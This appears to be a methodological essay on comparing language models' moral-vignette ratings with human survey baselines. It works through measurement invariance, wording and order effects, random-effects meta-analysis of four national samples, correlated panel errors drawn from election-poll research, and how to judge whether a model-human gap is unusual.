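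To test invariance, researchers need several questions about each trait. They fit the equation to all groups at once, force the loadings or intercepts to be equal across groups, and check whether the fit gets noticeably worse. If only one vignette has a harsher verb, it will stand out from the others. But if "extremely wrong" sounds milder in one language than in another, every rating may shift by about the same amount, and the test can't distinguish this shift from a real difference in the trait. Groups can therefore pass the test even if their ratings aren't comparable.

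The evidence for the vignettes' configural invariance is fairly good. Marques and colleagues analysed which of the São Paulo students' ratings rose and fell together, and found that 12 of the 16 loyalty vignettes clearly grouped together, as did 10 of the 14 for authority and 7 of the 10 for sanctity. Only 6 of the 11 liberty vignettes did. A model with eight groups of vignettes fitted the ratings adequately, as it had in the United States. But similar groupings do not establish equal intercepts, and Jimenez Leal and colleagues found differences between countries in how the vignettes work, which leaves scalar invariance in doubt.

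### How much wording matters

The Portuguese translation shows how the intercept can change. In one English vignette a man tells his fiancée that she "has to" switch to his political party, and in another a man tells his girlfriend that she "must" convert to his religion. When translators who had not seen the English turned the Portuguese back into English, both phrases became "should". The original American researchers thought this made the violations less severe, and the team changed both translations to "has to" before collecting any ratings. At least 14 other vignettes also came back with altered meanings.

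Both vignettes belong to the liberty foundation, on which the São Paulo students were much harsher than the Americans. The weaker wording cannot explain this difference because the students never saw it. If the team had missed that wording, it would probably have narrowed the gap somewhat without anyone knowing.

Some changes were deliberate. In the English version, a girl says another girl is too ugly to be a varsity cheerleader. Brazilian schools don't usually have cheerleaders, so the translators tried "a model". The American researchers thought this lessened the insult, so the final version says the girl is too ugly to get into a party. This version makes sense to Brazilians, but only the researchers' judgement supports the claim that the two insults are equally cruel.

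Even within one language, the wording of a question can affect the answers. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) asked 740 MTurk participants in the United States to rate acts in 15 short stories from 1 (acceptable) to 9 (unacceptable). Each person judged whether the acts were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and half of them saw the word "morally" before the adjective. Average ratings ranged from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong". They concluded that the effects were small and that researchers can legitimately compare studies with different wordings.

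This seems right for most purposes. They found no wording effects for stories about deceit or drunk driving. But the word "morally" lowered the average rating for disgusting ways of eating from 4.09 to 3.37, a difference of 0.72, which corresponds to about 0.36 on the vignettes' 0-to-4 scale. The Latin American samples judged sanctity violations, which also include disgusting acts, between 0.24 and 0.57 points less harshly than the Americans did. So an effect that is small by the standards of experimental psychology can be about as large as the gaps between human samples.

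The way people take a survey may also shift their answers. If they are less frank with an interviewer than on a website, differences in candour could look like differences in values in a baseline that combines the two. However, face-to-face interviews have the advantage of almost ruling out AI respondents.

### People who disagree with themselves

People also give different answers to the same question at different times. Rehren asked 241 people, mostly British, the same six questions about sacrificing one person to save five, in three sessions about a week apart. Between the first two sessions, the share of people who changed their rating ranged from 28% for the dilemma about a surgeon killing a patient for his organs to 56% for the one about redirecting poisonous gas. Depending on the dilemma, 6% to 20% switched between thinking that the person should act and thinking that they should not.

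People also change their answers to ordinary moral questions, not only to dilemmas, which are meant to be difficult. Rehren compared the dilemma results with data from 127 people who had answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the older test of abstract principles, twice about two and a half years apart. Depending on the foundation, they changed between 44% and 51% of their answers and reversed between 13% and 20%. These rates are similar to those for the dilemmas, although the dilemma group waited only a week. This suggests that many of the changes were noise rather than new convictions, and Rehren found little sign that people had changed their minds for reasons.

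Such noise, the ε in Chew and colleagues' equation for survey answers, has little effect on a baseline's average, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel across hundreds of people. It affects the distribution more. If 500 people all held the same moderate view but each wavered by a point from day to day, a single survey would record a range of opinions. A model that consistently gave the moderate answer would then score badly on the Wasserstein distance, even though it matched each person's average view. Asking some respondents the same questions twice would show how much of the spread comes from real differences between people.

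### People and models do different tasks

Kirgis gave the models one vignette at a time, with no others for comparison, whereas the Americans rated 14 to 16 in a row. Someone who has just read about a man beating a horse may judge a rude mayor less severely than someone who starts with the mayor.

O'Hara and colleagues found an effect of this kind for three runaway-train dilemmas. The average rating for the three was 3.73 on the nine-point scale when diverting the train onto a side track came first, and 4.90 when it came last. This 1.17-point difference is far larger than any overall wording effect they found. Randomising the order balances such effects across respondents, but an average over many contexts is not the same as a rating without any context. A fairer test would show the model whole questionnaires in the same random orders that people saw.

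Researchers also have to tell the model whose answer they want, whereas a person who rates the mayor answers as themselves. A model told to answer as a typical American is predicting other people's opinions, and it can do this well while giving users quite different advice. A model told that it is a helpful assistant may report what it would tell a user, and only this answer bears directly on how the product behaves. If a study calls both answers "the model's values", the gap it measures between the model and the human baseline may change with the role.

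Forced choice also affects people and models differently. Surveys often leave out "it depends", and a person who wants that answer will usually pick something close to it or skip the question. A model may refuse. If 60% of its runs produce a refusal and the rest produce "not wrong", a score that excludes refusals is based only on the other 40%. Refusal is then much like nonresponse in a human survey, except that the missing and recorded answers come from the same model.

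Models' answers also change with the labels, option order and language, and reversing the options balances only the effect of order. Researchers cannot balance every phrasing, but they can use several and report how much the answers vary.

### Sorting the same 140 statements

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to give people and models the same task. They wrote 140 moral statements in English and asked 35 people in 22 countries to sort all of them into nine columns by priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, from eight at either end to 28 in the middle, so participants could not call everything extremely important and had to choose between values.

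Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families ranked the same statements from first to last. A program then put each model's top eight in the highest column, the next 12 in the column below, and so on. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how much its output varies.

The analysis had several steps:

1. Zheng and colleagues correlated every person's sort with every other person's, and extracted three shared viewpoints. They named these Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability.
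2. They treated each statement as a point in three dimensions, with its position in the three viewpoints as its coordinates.
3. For each model, they constructed a similar set of points from the differences between its ten repeated sorts.
4. They rotated one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and correlated the coordinates. They also compared the distances between all pairs of statements in the two sets.

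Both scores were low. The highest correlation after rotation was 0.37, for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the highest for the distances was 0.18. Some of the Gemini models scored close to zero.

These scores are hard to interpret because the human points reflect differences between people, while a model's points reflect differences between runs of the same model. Two of the Qwen models gave practically the same sort every time and therefore received no score, although their priorities were clear. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such cases indicate neither high nor low alignment. The same problem affects the factor tests of measurement invariance, which need many respondents who differ from one another, whereas a single model provides only repeated runs.

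Zheng and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that avoids this problem. They correlated each model's average sort with whichever of the three human viewpoints it matched best. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' priorities do seem to have differed from this group's. However, the group had only 35 people. Leaving out any one of them barely changed the three viewpoints, but this doesn't show that another 35 people would produce the same three.

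Paraphrasing the prompt apparently changed GPT-5.1's sorts about as much as the models' sorts differed from people's. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the instructions, the model's average sorts under the different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at the lower temperature and 0.30 at the higher one. Some disagreement was inevitable, because GPT-5.1 was the least consistent of the 12 models and each average came from only three runs. But its repeated sorts under a single prompt correlated at about 0.48, which implies that two averages of three runs should correlate at roughly 0.74 if the wording made no difference. Zheng and colleagues tested paraphrases on only this model, so the others may be less sensitive to wording.

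The protocol still improves on comparing answers from different questionnaires, because people and models see the same statements, face the same trade-offs and produce results in the same format. The procedures aren't identical, since people placed statements in columns and models wrote out a complete ranking, but the scores changed little when Zheng and colleagues used the models' raw rankings instead of the columns.

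### Rankings instead of averages

Comparing rankings may avoid some of the problems with ratings. If "extremely wrong" sounds milder in one language than in another, all the averages in that language may rise together, leaving the order of the acts unchanged. Random clicking also preserves the order, because it pulls every average towards the same midpoint. Loyalty came last among the six foundations for the Americans, Colombians, Peruvians and Argentines in the human samples, which offers some support for this approach.

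The rest of the order is less stable. The Americans put sanctity second, while the Colombians and Argentines put it fourth. The rank correlation with the American order is 0.93 for Peru, 0.83 for Colombia and 0.54 for Argentina, though these figures are rough because there are only six foundations. Rewording some questions can also change a ranking. Adding the word "morally" made people rate disgusting acts as more acceptable, but not deceit, so a survey that included the word would probably rank sanctity lower than one that left it out. AI-written answers pull the human ranking towards the model's, as they do with averages.

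Rankings, like correlations, don't show how severely people judge the acts overall. Someone who thinks every act on a list is monstrous could rank them in the same order as someone who minds none of them. When an assistant decides whether to warn a user, the severity of an act probably matters more than its rank.

Comparing only rankings would miss the main result in Kirgis's data. Both the Americans and the models rated loyalty violations as the least serious, so their rankings agree on loyalty. But the models rated these violations as even less serious than the Americans did, and the gap between their ratings is larger for loyalty than for any other foundation.

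## Combining several samples into one baseline

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis recommends combining several human samples from similar experiments into a baseline, but does not say how. Researchers can do this in at least four ways, and their choice can noticeably change the results they get from the same data.

### Four methods

| Method | What researchers have to assume | What they can report |
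|---|---|---|
| Showing samples side by side | The questions are comparable | Each sample's result |
| Pooling respondents | The mix of respondents is the mix they want | One average and one distribution |
| Random-effects meta-analysis | The samples' errors are unrelated | An average, the spread between samples, and a range for a new sample |
| Adjusting online panels with a probability sample | The probability sample is close to the truth, and what it reveals about the panels applies more widely | An estimate for one named population |

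Showing the samples side by side needs the weakest assumptions. A reader who sees average loyalty ratings of 1.99 for Argentina and 2.38 for Peru knows that the choice of sample matters. This works well for three or four samples, but with twenty the reader has no overall figure to use, and anyone who wants to show a large gap between the model and people can pick the sample whose ratings are furthest from the model's.

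Pooling means analysing all the respondents as a single sample. Each person counts equally, so each sample counts in proportion to its size. In *The Pipeline Project*, Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues (2015) had 25 research groups repeat ten studies of moral judgment. According to *Online Supplements for the Pipeline Project*, one set of these studies reached 3,183 people in 13 samples, including 1,038 people from MTurk and 39 from Harvard. In a pooled average, MTurk would count for 33% and Harvard for 1%. MTurk workers are cheap to recruit, but that doesn't justify giving their sample 27 times the weight of Harvard's. Recruiting more of them would pull the average further towards their views.

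Random-effects meta-analysis avoids this by making the sample, rather than the person, the main unit. It needs a longer explanation, which follows below.

The fourth method uses a small probability sample to correct a large online panel. Suppose researchers give 90 vignettes to a panel of 4,000 people and ten of the same vignettes to 400 randomly selected adults. On those ten, the panel is 0.15 points milder, so the researchers add 0.15 to its ratings of the other 80. This correction is accurate only if the panel is too mild by the same amount on every vignette. If it is 0.30 points too mild on loyalty and accurate on care, the corrected loyalty ratings will be 0.15 too low and the corrected care ratings 0.15 too high. The ten shared vignettes should therefore cover every foundation.

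This correction doesn't help if both groups rate all 90 vignettes. Subtracting the panel's measured bias from its average just gives the probability sample's average, so the 4,000 extra people add no information about it. They become useful if the researchers instead weight the panel to match the probability sample on traits that no census records, such as political views or trust in strangers. This relies on the same assumption as any other weighting.

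Adjustment is the only one of the four methods designed to estimate the views of a particular population. If the target is American adults, one good probability sample of Americans would probably give a better estimate than a collection of convenience samples from several countries.

### Disagreement that an average hides

Three of these methods can produce a single average, but an average of averages doesn't show how much the people within each sample disagreed. With equal weights, the American and Colombian ratings of the wedding between first cousins average 1.95. A model that answered "somewhat wrong" (2) every time would almost match this average, even though people who saw nothing morally wrong with the wedding make up about 36% of the combined baseline.

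Researchers can avoid this by combining the share of people who gave each answer instead of the averages. They can still weight the samples as they see fit, then compare the resulting distribution with the model's using the Wasserstein distance.

### The random-effects model

The model splits each sample's result into three parts:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the average rating in sample *i*, and μ is the average over all samples of the same general kind. The term uᵢ is how far the average in sample *i* would still be from μ if the researchers had surveyed an unlimited number of people in the same way. It includes real differences of opinion between populations, selection bias, and translation effects, which the model cannot separate. The term eᵢ is sampling error.

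The variance of the uᵢ is the between-sample variance, τ². Its square root, τ, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the ratings. If τ is 0.2, the true averages of the samples typically differ from μ by about 0.2 points.

The combined estimate is a weighted average, in which the weight of each sample is

wᵢ = 1 / (τ² + sᵢ²)

where sᵢ is the sample's standard error. When τ² is zero, the weights depend only on precision, and large samples dominate as they do in pooling. When τ² is large compared with the sampling errors, the weights are almost equal, because even a perfectly precise sample is informative only about its own source. For example, if individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point and τ is 0.2, the MTurk sample counts 1.6 times as much as the Harvard sample instead of 27 times. Schweinsberg and colleagues used weights of this kind for their main results.

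However, these weights don't reflect sample quality. A careful probability sample of 400 people would get about the same weight as a panel of 400 with many careless respondents.

### Loyalty in four samples

One example is the average loyalty ratings from the United States, Colombia, Peru and Argentina, which all cover the same 16 vignettes and have been converted to a scale from 0 to 4. The standard errors are approximate. Those for the Latin American samples are based on the 0.04 that Marques and colleagues report for a sample of similar size. The American one is larger because each American rated only a few of the loyalty vignettes.

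| Sample | Average loyalty rating | Standard error | Weight if pooled | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.99 | 0.06 | 30% | 24% |
| Colombia | 2.11 | 0.04 | 30% | 25% |
| Peru | 2.38 | 0.04 | 20% | 25% |
| Argentina | 1.99 | 0.04 | 20% | 25% |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the variance of the four averages. Their mean is 2.1175, the squared distances from it add up to 0.1015, and dividing by 3 gives 0.0338.
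2. Subtract the part that sampling error would produce by itself. The average of the squared standard errors is 0.0021, so τ² is 0.0338 − 0.0021 = 0.0317, and τ is about 0.18 points. Statisticians have several other ways to estimate τ², but this is the simplest.
3. Calculate the weights. They are 1/(0.0317 + 0.0036) = 28.3 for the United States and 1/(0.0317 + 0.0016) = 30.0 for each of the others. The weighted average is 2.12.
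4. Calculate the standard error of this average, which is 1 divided by the square root of the summed weights: 1/√118.3 = 0.092.

The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on each side, or 1.94 to 2.30. With only four samples this is too narrow, because it depends on an estimate of τ² that could easily be wrong. A correction by Knapp and Hartung makes two changes. It calculates the standard error from the observed distances between the samples and their weighted average:

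SE² = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂)² / [(k − 1) Σ wᵢ]

where *k* is the number of samples and μ̂ is the weighted average. It also replaces 1.96 with a multiplier from the t distribution, which is larger when there are few samples. Here the standard error is still 0.092, but the multiplier for four samples is 3.18, so the interval widens to between 1.83 and 2.41.

This interval concerns the average over many samples. A prediction interval is wider, because it concerns one new sample, which will have a deviation of its own:

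μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

For loyalty, the range is 2.12 ± 3.18 × √(0.0317 + 0.0085), or 1.48 to 2.76. A common alternative formula uses a larger multiplier for the same number of samples and gives 1.26 to 2.98. Both ranges are for the new sample's true average, so the average from a survey of 400 people could fall slightly further out.

Pooling the 2,033 respondents would give nearly the same average, 2.10, with a much smaller standard error of about 0.02. The resulting interval, roughly 2.06 to 2.14, doesn't include the American, Peruvian or Argentine average. It shows how precisely the researchers know the average of this mixture of people, and it would poorly predict the average of a new sample.

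If the Argentine sample had included 4,000 people instead of 400 and had the same average, the pooled figure would have fallen from 2.10 to 2.03, while the random-effects estimate would have stayed at 2.12.

Even the wider interval leaves out most human disagreement. A standard error of 0.04 in a sample of 494 students implies that their individual average ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.9. If all four samples have a similar spread, only about 4% of the total variation in people's loyalty ratings is between samples, and the rest is between people in the same sample.

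The estimate of 2.12 doesn't describe any actual population either. It gives about a quarter of the weight to Americans under 41 and three-quarters to members of a Latin American panel, and nobody would choose this mixture to represent humanity. It is meant to show how much a result can change with the sample.

### How little three samples reveal

An estimate of τ² from a few samples is very unreliable. Leaving out one of the four samples at a time gives the following results:

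| Sample left out | Estimate of τ from the other three |
|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.22 |
| United States | 0.20 |
| Argentina | 0.19 |
| Peru | 0.05 |

Without the Peru sample, researchers would have concluded that human samples nearly agree about loyalty. If they had included Peru but left out Colombia, their estimate of the disagreement would have been more than four times as large.

If the true averages follow a normal distribution, the number of samples determines how far the true spread may be from the observed one. The next table gives the 95% range and the multiplier for the small-sample correction.

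| Number of samples | Multiplier in place of 1.96 | True spread, as a multiple of the observed spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 25 | 2.06 | 0.8 to 1.4 |

For the three Latin American samples alone, the estimate of τ is 0.20, with a 95% range of 0.10 to 1.25. The upper end is hardly credible on a five-step scale, so three samples barely limit τ from above. The table suggests that increasing the number of samples from three to about ten brings the largest improvement.

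Statistical tests often miss small differences between samples. Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, calculated how often such tests would detect real differences between laboratories in 13 large replication projects. For a project with 12 laboratories, the chance of detecting a small amount of variation was between 21% and 26%. If a baseline study combines four samples and reports "no significant heterogeneity", that result is therefore weak evidence that the samples agree.

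Many studies report I² instead of τ. It is the percentage of the variation between results that sampling error doesn't explain:

I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where σ² is the typical squared standard error. For the loyalty averages, it is 0.0317/0.0338, or 94%. This sounds enormous, but it partly reflects the size of the samples. With a tenth as many people in each sample, σ² would be ten times as large and I² would fall to 60%, although the populations would disagree exactly as much as before. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues recommend reporting τ as well for this reason. A baseline in particular needs τ, because readers can compare it directly with a model's distance from the human average.

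Researchers with few samples can also look at other questions. The same calculation, with the same approximate standard errors, gives a τ of 0.03 for care, 0.07 for liberty, 0.17 for fairness and for authority, and 0.25 for sanctity. So the loyalty estimate is not unusual for these samples, and a typical value across the six foundations is about 0.16. But all six estimates come from the same four groups of people, so if Netquest's Peruvian pool attracts strict people, this will affect several foundations at once.

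### When samples share an error

The random-effects standard error is correct only if the samples' deviations are unrelated. Online panels may well violate this condition, since all of them miss people who would never join a panel.

Suppose that each panel has a typical bias of 5 percentage points, as likely to be too high as too low. Call the variance of the bias σ² (here 25) and the correlation between any two panels' biases ρ. The sum of *n* biases contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². An average divides the sum by *n*, so its variance is divided by *n*²:

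variance of the average bias = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With four independent panels, ρ is zero and the variance is 25/4, so the typical remaining bias is 2.5 points. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 25 × (0.5 + 0.125) = 15.6, and the typical bias is about 4 points. Adding more panels shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so the typical bias never falls below √(25 × 0.5), or about 3.5 points.

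| Number of panels | Unrelated biases | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

At a correlation of 0.5, any number of panels is at best as good as two independent ones, and at 0.2, as good as five. A researcher with four similar panels would therefore gain more from adding a different kind of source than from adding six more similar panels.

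A shared error also makes the samples look more consistent than they should. If every panel is 3 points too high, that error creates no differences between panels and so adds nothing to τ². With a typical bias of 5 points and a correlation of 0.5, the expected spread between panels is √(25 × 0.5), or 3.5 points. Random-effects analysis of four panels would, on average, give a standard error of about 3.5/√4 = 1.8 points, less than half the real typical error of 4 points.

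This weakens the loyalty example too, because Netquest recruited all three Latin American samples. If they count as one source, only two values are left to combine: the Latin American average of 2.16 and the American 1.99. The small-sample multiplier for two sources is 12.7, which gives an interval from about 1.0 to 3.2. That interval is probably too wide, since Peru and Argentina clearly differ, but treating the three countries as fully independent makes it too narrow.

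### The same problem in election polls

Comparing polls with election results has shown that polls of the same race share much of their error.

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 US state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. They used only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, so that few voters would have changed their minds afterwards. The typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what the usual margins of error imply. The polls' 95% confidence intervals included the election result for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor, and 88% of presidential polls.

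Errors this large could still cancel out in an average if they were independent from poll to poll. To test this, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues simulated unbiased polls with twice the usual sampling variance. The averages of the real polls were clearly further from the election results than the averages of the simulated ones, especially in races for senator and governor. So the polls in a race must have been wrong in the same direction.

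They then fitted a model with one bias for each election, shared by all its polls, plus extra variance for differences between polls. The shared bias averaged 2.1 points for Senate races, 2.3 for governors and 1.2 for presidential races. Averaging more polls of the same election does not reduce this shared bias.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the errors of two polls. If the shared biases follow a normal distribution, an average size of 2.1 points corresponds to a variance of about 6.9. The total squared error of a Senate poll was about 3.7², or 13.7, so roughly half of it was shared, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. For presidential polls, the correlation is about 0.36. Averaging seven polls, about the number in the data for each Senate race, would reduce the typical error from 3.7 points to about 2.8. If the errors were independent, it would fall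 to 1.4.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest several causes. Pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people, use similar rules to guess who will vote, and correct for nonresponse in similar ways. Some respondents may also misreport their intentions to every pollster. The errors also extended across questions, as polls for governor and senator in the same state tended to be biased in the same direction (a correlation of 0.45).

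*Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) extends this model to the 2016 presidential election. The bias was larger in that election than in earlier ones, and the paper attributes a sizeable part of the increase to undecided voters. Moral surveys that all omit the option "it depends" may share an error for a similar reason.

The comparison with polls may exaggerate the problem, because researchers who survey moral judgments don't have to predict who will vote. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suspect that presidential polls did better partly because turnout in those elections is easier to predict. But pollsters see the true result after every election and can adjust their methods. Across all the elections, their errors favoured neither party. Survey companies get no such feedback on moral questions, so a bias shared by all of them could last for decades.

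### How much moral judgments vary between laboratories

Large replication projects give better estimates of τ than any existing set of baselines, because many laboratories ask the same questions at about the same time. Most of the published figures are for effects, meaning differences in answers between two versions of a question.

Schweinsberg and colleagues chose laboratories where they expected each of their ten effects to appear, and they predicted no cultural differences. They found large differences in a study of tipping, in which participants judged a customer who left the full tip in pennies and another who left less money in notes. In the United States, participants thought worse of the customer who left pennies, by 0.74 standard deviations. Outside the United States, the average effect was 0.30, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.82, and in the Netherlands it was reversed (−0.46).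 Heterogeneity (I²) was 90% for this effect and averaged 68% for the others. A study that used only the American samples would have wrongly presented the result as a general fact about human moral judgment.

Nationality explained much less of the variation in the other effects. When Schweinsberg and colleagues removed the samples from outside the United States, I² fell by only about 11 percentage points on average, so American samples also differed from one another. The type of respondent may be part of the reason, since five of the effects were larger in the general population than among students, and one was smaller. Researchers who want an American baseline therefore need several American sources, just as they would need several countries for a global one.

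*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2018) is more reassuring. It retested 28 psychology findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, giving each study to about half of the samples. Only 11 of the 28 effects varied significantly between samples, and τ was above 0.20 for just one. Whether people took part online or in a laboratory made little difference. Klein and colleagues concluded that the results depended more on the effect being studied than on the sample.

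Many of the 28 effects were close to zero, however, and an effect that doesn't exist has little room to vary. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues looked at 68 effects from Many Labs 2 and 12 similar projects and found that larger effects varied more (a correlation of 0.77 between the size of an effect and τ, for those measured in standard deviations). Their results for some of the moral questions in Many Labs 2 fit this pattern:

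| Effect | Samples | Average, as a correlation | τ | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one | 59 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 93% |
| First pair of trolley dilemmas | 59 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 54% |
| Second pair of trolley dilemmas | 60 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 12% |
| Political leaning and moral foundations | 60 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 65% |

Even the first effect would appear in almost any new sample, because its average is more than four times τ. The correlation between politics and moral foundations is less likely to appear. Its average is 0.13 and its τ is 0.09, so in a new sample it could be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.31. That uncertainty matters for adjustment, because weighting a panel by politics corrects its moral ratings only as far as the two are related. The São Paulo students' correlation of 0.21 for loyalty is well within this range, but another population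 might show no relationship.

A human baseline needs levels, which may vary more between samples than effects do. One of Schweinsberg and colleagues' studies gives a rough sense of how much. Participants read about a company accused of using a harmful food additive and rated the company on scales from 1 to 9 (for example, from immoral to moral). The original participants were 153 Northwestern University students, and about 3,750 people took part in the replications.

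| What the company did | Original students | All replications, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Did not invite an investigation | 3.93 | 3.42 |
| Announced an independent investigation | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Was investigated and found innocent | 6.36 | 6.44 |
| Was investigated and found guilty | 3.97 | 3.70 |

Two of the four average ratings differ by about half a point between the students and the larger group, in opposite directions. With fewer than 40 students per version, each student average has a standard error of about 0.2, so chance could explain part of these differences. If the students had been the human baseline, a model whose ratings matched the larger group's would have looked too harsh on the company that did nothing and too lenient on the one that invited investigators.

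The larger group is not a neutral standard either, because these averages pool the respondents and more than a quarter of them came from MTurk. *Data from a pre-publication independent replication initiative examining ten moral judgement effects*, by Tierney, Schweinsberg and colleagues, provides the individual answers from both the original studies and the replications, so researchers could calculate τ for the levels as well as for the effects. This would be a cheap way to find out how much moral ratings usually vary between samples before anyone pays for new surveys.

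### Which samples to include

Because the calculation gives every large sample similar weight, the result depends largely on which samples are chosen. Four rules would prevent the most serious problems.

Researchers should include a sample only if its documentation says where the respondents came from, what quotas applied and whom the survey excluded. A short label isn't enough to judge whether two samples might share an error. *Online Supplements for the Pipeline Project*, for example, classifies both the MTurk workers and 251 visitors to yourmorals.org, a website where people take questionnaires about their own morality, as "general population". People who seek out such a site are presumably more interested in morality than most, which is not clear from the label.

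The samples should come from different sources so that their faults differ. Two panels run by separate companies may still recruit through the same advertisements and attract many of the same people. Errors are likely to be less related across a student sample, a panel recruited by post and a set of face-to-face interviews. However, a sample with severe problems, such as a large share of AI-written answers, could harm the baseline more than its independence helps. If several samples come from one source, researchers can combine them and treat the result as a single sample, or at least report how doing so changes the interval.

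Respondents in every sample should have answered the same questions on the same scale. Converting a scale from 1–5 to 0–4 is easy, but different questions are harder to reconcile. Using the full set of vignettes instead of the 90 that the Latin American researchers translated raises the American average for liberty by 0.22 points, which is more than τ for loyalty. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, a Polish study, used only three loyalty vignettes, one of them altered, so including its sample would mean scoring loyalty in every sample on just the two unaltered vignettes.

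Questions that look the same in two surveys can also differ by a single word. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* uses 30 of the vignettes, but where a student in the original calls "her professor" a fool, the new version says "her liberal professor" or "her conservative professor". Ratings of the new version depend partly on what people think of liberals and conservatives, so they don't belong in a baseline with the original ratings. Translations need the same scrutiny, because a shared item number doesn't establish that a question measures the same thing in each language (measurement invariance).

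Researchers should also know when each survey was done, because opinions change and recent surveys may contain AI-written answers. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues limited their study of election polls to the last three weeks before the election. They then checked 7,040 polls from the last 100 days of campaigns and found that the typical error was about the same a month before the election as a week before. Researchers combining moral surveys could similarly choose a period of a few years and test whether older samples give different results. Repeating a survey at the same place helps separate the effects of time and location, as Schweinsberg and colleagues did when they gave four studies from 2007–2010 to new Northwestern students in 2015.

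Researchers should settle these rules before they see the ratings. Someone who had already seen them could probably find a respectable reason to exclude Peru from the loyalty example, such as doubts about the translation. Excluding Peru would cut the estimate of τ from 0.18 to 0.05. The human samples would then seem to agree closely, and a modest gap between them and a model would look much more unusual than it is.

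## When a difference between model and humans means something

If a language model's ratings of sanctity violations exactly matched the Colombians' ratings, a study with only the American baseline would report a gap of 0.45 points. Researchers can check whether a gap is unusual by comparing it with human-to-human distance, the difference between two human samples on the same measure.

### Distances between people as a scale

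The next table makes this comparison for an invented model and the four samples that rated the same Moral Foundations Vignettes.

| | Sanctity | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.83 | 1.99 |
| Colombia | 2.38 | 2.11 |
| Peru | 2.59 | 2.38 |
| Argentina | 2.26 | 1.99 |
| Invented model | 2.45 | 1.20 |
| Average distance between two human samples | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Largest distance between two human samples | 0.57 | 0.39 |
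| Average distance from the model to a human sample | 0.20 | 0.92 |

On sanctity, the model is 0.38 points milder than the Americans. The American average has a standard error of about 0.06, so the gap is highly statistically significant. But the model's average lies between those of the Colombians and Peruvians, and it is closer to the human samples than they typically are to one another. On loyalty, the model is milder than every sample, and its average distance from them is more than twice the largest distance between any two samples.

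A model can be closer to the samples than they are to each other without being a better representative of humanity. If each sample's average varies around the overall average μ with a variance of τ² + s² (real differences plus sampling error), the expected squared distances are

between two human samples: 2(τ² + s²)

between a model with average *m* and a human sample: (m − μ)² + τ² + s²

The squared distance between a human sample and a model exactly at the overall human average, μ, would be half the squared distance between two human samples. If the two distances are equal, the model is about as far from μ as a typical human sample is, so its difference from humans is unremarkable, though it is not a perfect match.

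Small samples inflate the human-to-human distance against which the model is judged. With 25 people per sample and a standard deviation of one point, the means of two samples from the same population would typically differ by 0.28 points by chance. A researcher could therefore make almost any model look human by comparing it with tiny panels. One safeguard is to split each sample randomly in half and measure the distance between the halves, which shows how much of the human-to-human distance is noise.

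The idea also applies to agreement on labels. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models sorted 90 items from an astronomy project by outcome. The two human raters barely agreed (a kappa of 0.17), while kappas for pairs of models ranged from 0.20 to 0.71. The paper concludes that a human reference this unreliable cannot validate any judge. Human agreement varies widely by task. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists public datasets with kappas from 0.09 to 0.94, so researchers need to measure agreement on their own task instead of borrowing a figure from another.

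### Three ranges that are easy to confuse

For the loyalty ratings, researchers could put three very different ranges around the combined average of 2.12.

| Range | Loyalty ratings | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 1.83 to 2.41 | How precisely the researchers know the average over many comparable samples |
| 95% prediction interval | 1.48 to 2.76 | Where the average of a new, comparable sample would probably fall |
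| Middle 95% of individuals | about 0.3 to 3.9 | How much people differ from one another |

The last row assumes that people's own average ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.9 within each sample and follow a normal distribution.

A model that averaged 1.6 would differ significantly from the human average, but a new human sample might well average 1.6 too. An average of 1.2 would be unusual even for a human sample, though about one person in six is at least that mild. The relevant comparison depends on the claim. A model that gives millions of users the same advice has an influence more like that of a population's average than that of one mild person.

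Confusing the first two ranges can make ordinary models look unusual. With 100 samples, the confidence interval for loyalty would shrink to about ±0.04 points and exclude most of the human samples and nearly every model. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* warns of the same confusion in medical research.

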